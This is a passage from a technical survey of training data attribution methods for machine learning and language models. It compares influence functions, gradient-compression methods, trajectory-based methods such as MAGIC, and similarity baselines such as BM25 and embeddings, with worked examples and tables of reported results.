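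$$H = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 6 & 14 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 3.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *H*⁻¹ by the gradient at the mislabelled point, (1, 3), gives (−0.8, 1.2). The estimated influence at *x*′ is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.3 \times (-0.8 + 1.2x')$$

Without the mislabelled point, every label is 0, so every prediction is 0 too. The true influence is therefore the current prediction, −0.2 + 0.3*x*′. The last three columns below show the shape of each curve, scaled to 1 at the mislabelled point.

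| Input *x*′ | True influence | Influence function | Shape of both | Shape without the Hessian | Shape with damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.84 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 3.33 |

The influence function's estimate is exactly proportional to the true effect of removal, but only 30% as large. In linear regression, the estimate always equals the true effect times 1 minus the example's leverage, which is 0.7 here. With two parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage would be 0.002, and the gap would be negligible. Without the Hessian, the gradients alone give the wrong sign at 0 because they don't account for the line pivoting, with one end rising and the other falling.

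### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires the model to be at a minimum of its training loss and the Hessian to be invertible. Large networks usually satisfy neither condition.

Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, note that the Hessian has no inverse if the model has more parameters than training examples, because the data then leave the loss flat in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces *H* with *H* + λ*I*. A direction with curvature *c* then contributes in proportion to 1/(*c* + λ) instead of 1/*c*, so flat directions no longer dominate. But damping also changes the influence curve. In the four-point example, λ = 1 removes the negative influence at 0, and a much larger λ would give the curve without the Hessian. Deng and colleagues warn in their survey that too little damping can badly reduce accuracy, and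 that the right amount is hard to choose without results from retraining to compare against.

The loss of a network can also curve downwards in some directions, which would reverse the sign of their contributions. For squared error, the Hessian has two parts:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top}_{G} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[f(x_i) - y_i\big]\nabla^2 f(x_i)$$

Only the second part can curve downwards. Most methods therefore keep only the first, *G*, which researchers call the Gauss–Newton matrix.

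Most networks also stop training before they reach a minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), worked out what the damped formula estimates in that case. Starting from the finished parameters θₛ, it approximates the solution of

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\big(f(x_i, \theta),\, f(x_i, \theta_s)\big) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

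with ε = −1/*n*. *D* measures how far each new prediction departs from the old one, and for squared error it is half the squared difference. The solution raises the loss on *z* while keeping the predictions on the training inputs, and the parameters themselves, close to where they were. At ε = 0 the solution is θₛ whether or not training had converged, and differentiating as before gives −(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θₛ). Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response function. It measures the finished model's sensitivity to the example, so even a correct calculation can be a poor estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

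The better the model memorises an example, the more the influence function underestimates the effect of removing it, because the example's gradient shrinks towards zero. In the earlier regression with training points at −2, 0 and 2, the wrong label at 0 raises the prediction there by 0.91. The remaining error is only 0.09, so the influence function estimates a rise of 0.085.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examine the same problem with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Cross-entropy is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. They compare its gradient with that of the negative log-odds:

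$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At *p* = 0.999, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one test, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the right documents. Log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. It is easier to check whether a method finds the document that states a fact than whether it predicts the effect of removing that document. But on a separate benchmark, log-odds gradients also improved the results of retraining tests for all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times.

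In an early critique, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates are sensitive to model size and training settings. Some of that fragility may come from comparing the estimates with the effect of retraining without one example, which is noisy and slightly different from what the formula estimates. Later work that differentiates through the training run suggests that approximations cause much of the rest.

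### Methods that need only the finished model

A model with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

K-FAC does this one layer at a time. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's input *a* and the loss gradient δ at its output. As Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, explain, K-FAC averages the two separately:

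$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \overline{aa^\top} \otimes \overline{\delta\delta^\top}$$

The bars denote averages, and ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 280 trillion entries, and the two averaged matrices together have 34 million. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. Both methods ignore interactions between layers and cover only linear and convolutional layers.

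Heo and colleagues compared several scalable methods with retraining on GPT-2, a small language model, and found that EK-FAC was the most accurate. Its most demanding step is computing the gradient of every training example. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 16 GB, so researchers must either recompute all of them for each new batch of queries or compress and store them.

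TRAK, introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix *P* with far fewer rows than columns. It then works in the smaller space:

$$\text{score} = (P g_{x'})^\top \big(P G P^\top\big)^{-1} (P g_z)$$

where *g* is a gradient. It usually averages over several trained models, and each needs its own gradients. Random projection roughly preserves large similarities but adds noise to small ones. For two gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers, the error in their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. That hardly matters for a near-copy with a cosine of 0.8, but it would swamp a distant example with a cosine of 0.001. A single randomly compressed score is therefore a poor guide to faint, distant influence.

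The compression can be crude. Zhang and Amiri flipped 20% of the labels in several text-classification datasets and used influence scores to find the flipped labels. Keeping a random selection of each gradient's entries worked about as well as random projection. In one set of tests, detection scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for random selection and 0.79 to 0.93 for projection, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for a method that left out the Hessian. Label errors have strong effects, though, so this is an easy test of compression.

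TrackStar, a method for large language models, also compresses gradients, but it estimates curvature from the gradients of both the training examples and the queries. It then scales every gradient to length 1. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared TrackStar with K-FAC and plain gradient similarity. K-FAC was best at finding the training sentences behind four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

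Heo and colleagues compress gradients less randomly. They keep the directions in which EK-FAC finds the most curvature, find the directions within those along which training gradients vary most, and store only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer. On GPT-2, 96 KB per example gave a higher linear datamodelling score (LDS) than any rival compression method did with 1,536 KB. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each example took 0.247 seconds to process and about 116 KB to store, instead of 62 GB. At that rate, one processor could handle a million examples in just under three days, and the compressed gradients would take up about 116 GB.

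Retraining a 32-billion-parameter model many times to check such scores is infeasible, so Heo and colleagues measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, this agreement correlated with the LDS at 0.95 for the top of each ranking and 0.84 for the whole ranking. The largest test, in Li, Le and colleagues' *LoRIF* (2026), used a model with 70 billion parameters. LoRIF stores gradients in a simplified low-rank form, and it scored 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as an earlier compression method on that model. However, the measure used there replaces retraining with a little further training on the top-ranked examples. On GPT-2, EK-FAC was more accurate than LoRIF but orders of magnitude slower.

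Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the finished model and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the parameters near their starting point. At each step they record the loss on every training example and query. The influence of example *i* on the loss at a query *q* is then

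$$\text{BIF}(i, q) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L_i(\theta),\, L_q(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the losses at four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a training example and 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 on a query. Their covariance is 0.01. The influence is the negative of this, −0.01, so giving the example more weight would lower the query's loss. If the loss has a well-defined minimum, the leading term of this estimate is the classical influence function.

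In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC but took about five times as long. In much larger language models, Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training texts against 18 queries, and the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which first has to fit its curvature matrices. They could not check accuracy at that size, and in a language model with 14 million parameters the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. In a conference talk, they said the method is currently limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and that it is still unclear how to choose its settings.

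### Methods that follow training

Saved checkpoints make it possible to estimate what an example did during training. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up one-step effects over several checkpoints θₖ, each with its own learning rate ηₖ:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, x') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(x', \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

It takes little compute beyond the gradients, but it ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. Unrolling includes this. Suppose training skips example *z* at step *j* and then continues for the rest of its *T* steps as before. To first order, the loss at *x*′ changes by

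$$\eta_j\, \nabla L(x', \theta_T) \cdot \Big( (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{j+1} H_{j+1})\, \nabla L(z, \theta_j) \Big)$$

Each later step multiplies the change in the parameters by *I* − η*H*, which multiplies its component in a direction with curvature *c* by 1 − η*c*. If η = 0.1, after 50 steps 0.5% of the component remains where *c* = 1, and 95% remains where *c* = 0.01.

This also explains where the inverse Hessian comes from. If the example contributes to every step, its effects in a direction with curvature *c* add up to

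$$\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1 - \eta c)^t = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta c)^T}{c}$$

As *T* grows, this approaches 1/*c*, the weight that the inverse Hessian gives the direction. After 50 steps, however, the direction with *c* = 0.01 has a weight of 4.9 instead of 100. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as damping. SOURCE, a 2024 method, uses this kind of formula. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints.

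The formula above assumes plain gradient steps, but most large models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that follows AdamW's updates. They used rank correlation to compare both versions' estimates with the true effect of leaving one example out of one training step.

| Model and learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Following AdamW |
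|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier, 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates. They also got worse the more training steps came after the example, because each step adds error.

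*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. It then differentiates a prediction backwards through every training step, which gives the prediction's exact derivative with respect to each example's weight. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) saves a few states and recomputes the others when needed. With 10,000 steps and a branching factor of 10, this takes about 40 saved states and five times the original number of training steps.

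When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison favours MAGIC because it tests predictions for one particular run, whereas the other methods estimate an average over runs. But it shows that a linear estimate can predict the effect of removing a small fraction of the examples almost perfectly if the derivative is exact. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed.

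MAGIC is harder to apply to long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) applied it to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over the whole run, that would multiply it by at least 10⁵², more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative prevented the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, MAGIC's median LDS was at least 0.86, while an estimate from the gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS close to zero on the same tests.

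Even accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.09, although the same kinds of text, such as worked examples and simple sums, still had the largest effects. An influence curve from one run of MAGIC may therefore describe a single example's effect in that run very well but be almost useless for predicting its effect in the next. Averaging over seeds would give an estimate of influence as Feldman and Zhang define it, but it multiplies the computation required.

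MAGIC already takes three to five times the compute of training for each query. On CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times the compute of training, but this amount barely changed with the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute MAGIC needs by differentiating combinations of queries and estimating the individual influences from the results.

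| Backward passes for 500 queries | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Their other version, which minimises the total error in the influence values, had an LDS of only 0.34 with 100 passes on CIFAR-10, even though its relative error was 0.16. A few queries with very large influences dominate the total error, so a method can have a low total error and still be wrong about most queries. The version with the better LDS had a relative error of 0.78, so neither version would be ideal for measuring reach.

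### Large gradients and normalisation

A few training examples often have the highest influence scores for many unrelated queries, because the score multiplies the lengths of the training and query gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three queries each have a gradient of length 1. A garbled training photograph whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with each query's gradient scores 2 for all three. Each query also has a closely related training example, whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, but that example scores only 0.9.

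Normalisation divides each gradient by its length, so the scores become 0.2 for the garbled photograph and 0.9 for the close relatives. *RelatIF* similarly divides each example's influence by the size of its overall effect on the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, use this kind of normalisation with EK-FAC to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. For Bayesian influence functions, the equivalent is to replace the covariance with a correlation. In the example with four steps, the covariance of 0.01 becomes a correlation of 0.8.

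Normalisation also changes how far an influence seems to extend. If a score above 0.5 counts as appreciable, the garbled photograph has an appreciable influence on all three queries before normalisation and on none afterwards. Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient rescales its whole influence curve, so the measured extent changes only because the threshold stays fixed. Dividing by the length of each query's gradient as well changes the shape of the curve. The table shows this for the line fitted to four points, with lengths and angles weighted by the inverse Hessian.

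| Input *x*′ | Influence, relative to the example itself | With unit-length gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.87 |

The wrong label shifts the prediction at 10 four times as much as at 3, but after normalisation its influence at 10 seems the same as at 2. A normalised score measures how closely two inputs pull the parameters in the same direction, which helps to find examples specific to a query, but measuring reach requires the unnormalised influence.

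Normalisation can also rank the wrong examples too highly. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the source of facts in Wikipedia text, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text. Normalisation may also be counterproductive for finding label errors, because a large error is one cause of a long gradient.

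### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on the size of the model, the number of queries and what remains from training.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that is cheap to train | Retraining on random subsets, or unrolling averaged over seeds | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Repeatable training run, few queries | MAGIC | Three to five times the compute of training per query; unreliable over very long runs |
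| A few saved checkpoints | SOURCE, or TracIn if compute is short | SOURCE simplifies training; TracIn ignores later steps |
| Finished model of up to about 3 billion parameters, few queries | Bayesian influence functions | Settings are hard to choose |
| Finished model, many queries | EK-FAC | Needs every training gradient |
| Tens of billions of parameters, or queries that arrive over time | Compressed gradients, as in TrackStar, LoRIF or Heo and colleagues' method | No retraining checks at that size |

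Most of these methods start from one prediction and score many training examples, whereas measuring reach means starting from one training example and looking at many predictions. This often takes less compute. With an influence function, one solves for (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) once and multiplies the result by the gradient of each probe input. With a repeatable training run, one can carry the derivative forwards instead of backwards to track how the parameters respond to the weight of that one example. Chen and colleagues use such forward passes as a step in their method. A single pass gives the change in the final parameters, which can be used to estimate the example's influence at any number of inputs.

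## Using similarity as a substitute for influence

Most influence estimates need a gradient for every training example. A common shortcut is to find the training examples most similar to the query (the input whose prediction one wants to explain) and assume that they shaped the prediction. This takes much less computation, and in some tests it beats influence functions. But in several of those tests, a method can score well just by finding similar examples, whether or not they changed the prediction.

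### Four similarity scores

The simplest score is raw input distance with the sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{input}}(x, x') = -\|x - x'\|^2$$

It needs no model. For text, the equivalent is word overlap, and the standard formula is BM25, which comes from search engines. For a query *q* and a training text *d*,

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \frac{c_w\,(k + 1)}{c_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell})}$$

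Here *N* is the number of training texts, *n*_w is the number that contain the word *w*, *c*_w is the number of times *w* occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the length of *d*, and ℓ̄ is the average length. The settings *k* and *b* are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a million texts, a word found in ten has a weight of 11.5, and a word found in half has a weight of 0.7. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. In a text of average length, two uses of a word count 1.4 times as much as one, and many uses count at most 2.2 times as much.

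Embedding cosine compares the embeddings φ of the two inputs:

$$s_{\text{emb}}(x, x') = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

The embeddings can come from the model under study or from a separate model built for text search. If they come from a separate model, the ranking is the same for every model trained on the data, as it is with BM25 and input distance.

Gradient cosine uses the same formula but replaces each example's embedding with the gradient of its loss. This requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass for each example. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, timed several scores on 10,000 chat examples for a model with 1 billion parameters. A separate embedding model took about 2 minutes, the model's own embeddings 4 minutes, and gradient similarity 23 minutes. LESS, a data-selection method based on gradient cosine, took 80 minutes. Gradients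 also need a lot of storage. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), the compressed gradients of 365 million web passages took up 87 terabytes.

### When similarity is enough

An influence function multiplies the error at a training example by that example's similarity to the query, ∇*f*(*x*′)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*f*(*x*). To measure the effect on the query's loss, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) also multiplies by the error at the query. For a model with one output, this error is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change their ranking by size of influence.

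If training adjusts only the final layer, ∇*f* is the embedding. Cosine similarity between embeddings then ranks training examples by influence roughly correctly if the examples have similar errors and embeddings of similar length, and if *H* is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This last condition fails when many embeddings point in the same direction. Koh and Liang dropped the factors in the influence formula one at a time for their classifier of ones and sevens. When they left out the training example's error, many images with almost no influence appeared to have a lot.

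A small linear model shows how badly similarity can mislead about influence. Its inputs are two numbers for each photograph, how much it looks like a cat and how much sofa it shows, and it should output 1 for "cat" and −1 for "chair". The training set has ten cats at (1, 0), labelled 1, and one empty sofa at (0, 1), labelled −1. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. For a query photograph of a cat beside a sofa, at (1, 0.3), the trained model outputs 0.72.

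| | One of the cats | The sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| Cosine with the query | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Weight of its label in the prediction | 0.099 | 0.273 |
| Its label minus the prediction for it without it | 0.011 | −1 |
| Influence (the product of the last two rows) | 0.001 | −0.273 |

The sofa is much less similar to the query than any of the cats, but it has 250 times as much influence as a single cat. Removing one cat changes almost nothing because the other nine already lead the model to the same answer, but removing all ten would lower the output by 0.99. Similarity can therefore be used to find an influential group of examples even when each member has little influence alone.

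Similarity can also rank training examples when an influence function can't. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes a case where the influence function is exactly zero for every training point. The nearest neighbours may still show what the model learned from, but not which example's removal would change the prediction.

### Tests based on class membership

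In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed three checks for any method that explains a prediction by pointing to a similar training example:

1. The ranking of training examples should change completely if a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one.
2. The top-ranked example should belong to the class that the model predicted.
3. If the experimenters merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train on those, the top-ranked example should still come from the query's original class.

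The checks used six datasets of images, text and tables, with 500 test inputs each time and ten repetitions. The percentages below are average success rates.

| Score | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distance | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Embedding cosine, last layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Embedding cosine, all layers | Not on every dataset | 87.1% | 73.8% |
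| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function, normalised | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient inner product | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions did badly because of a few training examples with very long gradients, like the garbled photograph. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, and they explain its success with a linear classifier, for which

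$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r') \times \cos(x, x')$$

Here *g* and *g*′ are the gradients for the two examples, and *r* is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the labelled class. If two examples have the same label, cos(*r*, *r*′) is never negative. Unlike input distance and embeddings, gradient cosine therefore uses the training labels, which gives it an advantage in the second check. The third check is fairer, because cos(*r*, *r*′) alone did no better than chance there.

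Neither class check measures whether the top-ranked example changed the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues present them as minimum requirements for an explanation that users will find plausible, so a high score is not evidence that the influence estimates are accurate.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a similar standard in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and reached a broader conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on datasets with known categories, then checked whether each method matched a query to training examples from the query's category. The gradient methods were two approximate influence functions and a plain gradient product.

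| Accuracy | Llama 2: best gradient method | Llama 2: embeddings | Mistral: best gradient method | Mistral: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% | 43.8% | 92.2% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |

The embeddings were less impressive at finding all the harmful examples. With Mistral, only 16.1% of them ranked near the top.

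Li and colleagues argue that influence functions are unsuited to language models, partly because, they say, the Hessian in this kind of fine-tuning has few directions of real curvature, so damping makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This would explain why the influence functions did little better than plain gradient products. They also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests. This second argument is weaker, because an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

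The standard itself is also questionable. The emotion dataset has 1,000 examples in five categories, so a typical example shares its category with about 200 others that teach the model much the same thing, and removing it would probably change very little. Li and colleagues did retrain on the examples that each method selected, and the embeddings' selections gave better models on the emotion and sentence tasks. But any selection that covers the right categories should teach those tasks well, so the retraining test also rewards similarity.

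The result also depends on which gradient method is used. Kachler and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked 66 toxic examples, hidden among 10,000, ahead of the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LESS scored 0.66, the model's own embeddings 0.40, and DataInf, one of the influence functions that Li and colleagues tested, 0.15. In a broader benchmark, *DATE-LM* (2025) found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough.

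### Finding the text that states a fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods can find the sentences that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia sentences with one name masked, and kept only the queries it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each query, the methods ranked every sentence stating the fact and about 300 distractors. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries.

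BM25 scored 0.78, embeddings 0.64 and TracIn 0.49, even though BM25 uses no information from the model. The gap would probably be wider in a search of the full dataset, because using a short list can only raise the other two methods' scores. The best embeddings came from the model's first layer, which suggests that they too worked largely by matching words.

Real facts may be a poor test, though, because the model may have partly learned them already, which leaves little gradient for TracIn to measure. Akyürek and colleagues repeated the test with invented facts about invented entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", to reduce word overlap. TracIn now scored 1.00, embeddings 0.996 and BM25 0.88. Of the top ten results, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25.

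*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25 did much worse on paraphrased text and that one of BM25's top results contradicted the query. It also reports that TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same masked word, regardless of which fact they stated.

Chang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They applied TrackStar, the compressed-gradient method described earlier, to 5,415 facts and checked whether the top-ranked texts stated each fact. They also took one further training step on each of the top ten texts and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer.

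| Texts ranked by | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | Web text: reciprocal rank | Web text: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Separate embedding model | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and embeddings were much better than gradient methods at finding texts that state a fact, but much worse at finding texts that raise the probability the model assigns to it. Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52%, less than the texts retrieved by TrackStar, a gradient method, did.

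Many of the training texts TrackStar retrieves support an answer without stating it. For the claim that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, its top result was a family record for a Lars Johan Larsson, which may teach the model to associate certain names with Sweden. Other results looked like noise, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the city where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar retrieved more texts that state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, but its results never fully matched the set of texts that state the fact.

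### Supporting text and influential text

These results don't show that either approach is better, because the text that states a fact may not be the text that changed the prediction. Each approach was also tested in ways that suit it. BM25 scores texts by shared words, and a sentence that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it. Gradient methods estimate the effect of a training step, which is what Chang and colleagues measured.

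They also took their measurement at the end of training, when sentences stating well-known facts may have small gradients. The modest effect of these sentences therefore doesn't show that they contributed little earlier.

The ranking of methods can change even on one-step tests. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained small GPT-2-style models and generated sentences with them. For each method, they took a training step on its top ten texts and recorded the relative change in the generated sentence's probability, counting rises and falls alike.

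| Texts ranked by | Wikipedia | Novels and other books |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Separate embedding model | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| Their own method | 77.7% | 355.1% |

TrackStar was barely better than chance, while BM25 did well on factual text. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's query-specific curvature estimate, and their models were much smaller than Chang and colleagues' largest, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Berdoz and colleagues' own method briefly trains one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then looks for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two. They also retrained without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 texts, and the loss on the generated sentences rose most when they removed the texts their own method had chosen. This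 tests influence more directly than any of the other comparisons, but it covers only four sentences.

Finding supporting text is useful in itself, for example when an auditor wants to know whether an answer has a source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a test for this from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The test includes decoys on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best standard search method had an average recall of 35.0% in its top ten results, and a ranker trained for the task reached 52.2%. Word overlap is therefore an unreliable guide even to supporting text when other documents use the same words.

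Predicting how far a correction will spread requires identifying the texts that influence a model's prediction rather than those that support it. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained models on filtered corpora and found that influential sentences are relevant on average but don't always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

### What gradient cosine responds to

Researchers often treat a high gradient cosine as a sign that two examples need the same skill. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice with four lettered options, and structured data, so that they could separate the task from the answer format. They compared the resulting 35 datasets in eight language models.

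Datasets with the same kind of answer but different tasks had a gradient cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise in individual gradients, compared with about zero for datasets with the same questions but different kinds of answer. This pattern held throughout pretraining and later training, and also appeared in the data LESS selected. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS chose examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as random selection would.

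Gradient cosine's sensitivity to format is a problem if it is read as a measure of shared meaning, but not necessarily if it is used to estimate influence. A training step on one multiple-choice answer may well affect other multiple-choice answers more than it affects the same question in another form. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on matching formats often improves benchmark scores. If gradient cosine estimates influence accurately here, a correction written as a multiple-choice question may do little to fix the same error in ordinary prose.

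### Agreement between methods

Similarity scores and gradient methods can rank training examples very differently, so the choice between them matters. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents each time. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

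They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. When the methods used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

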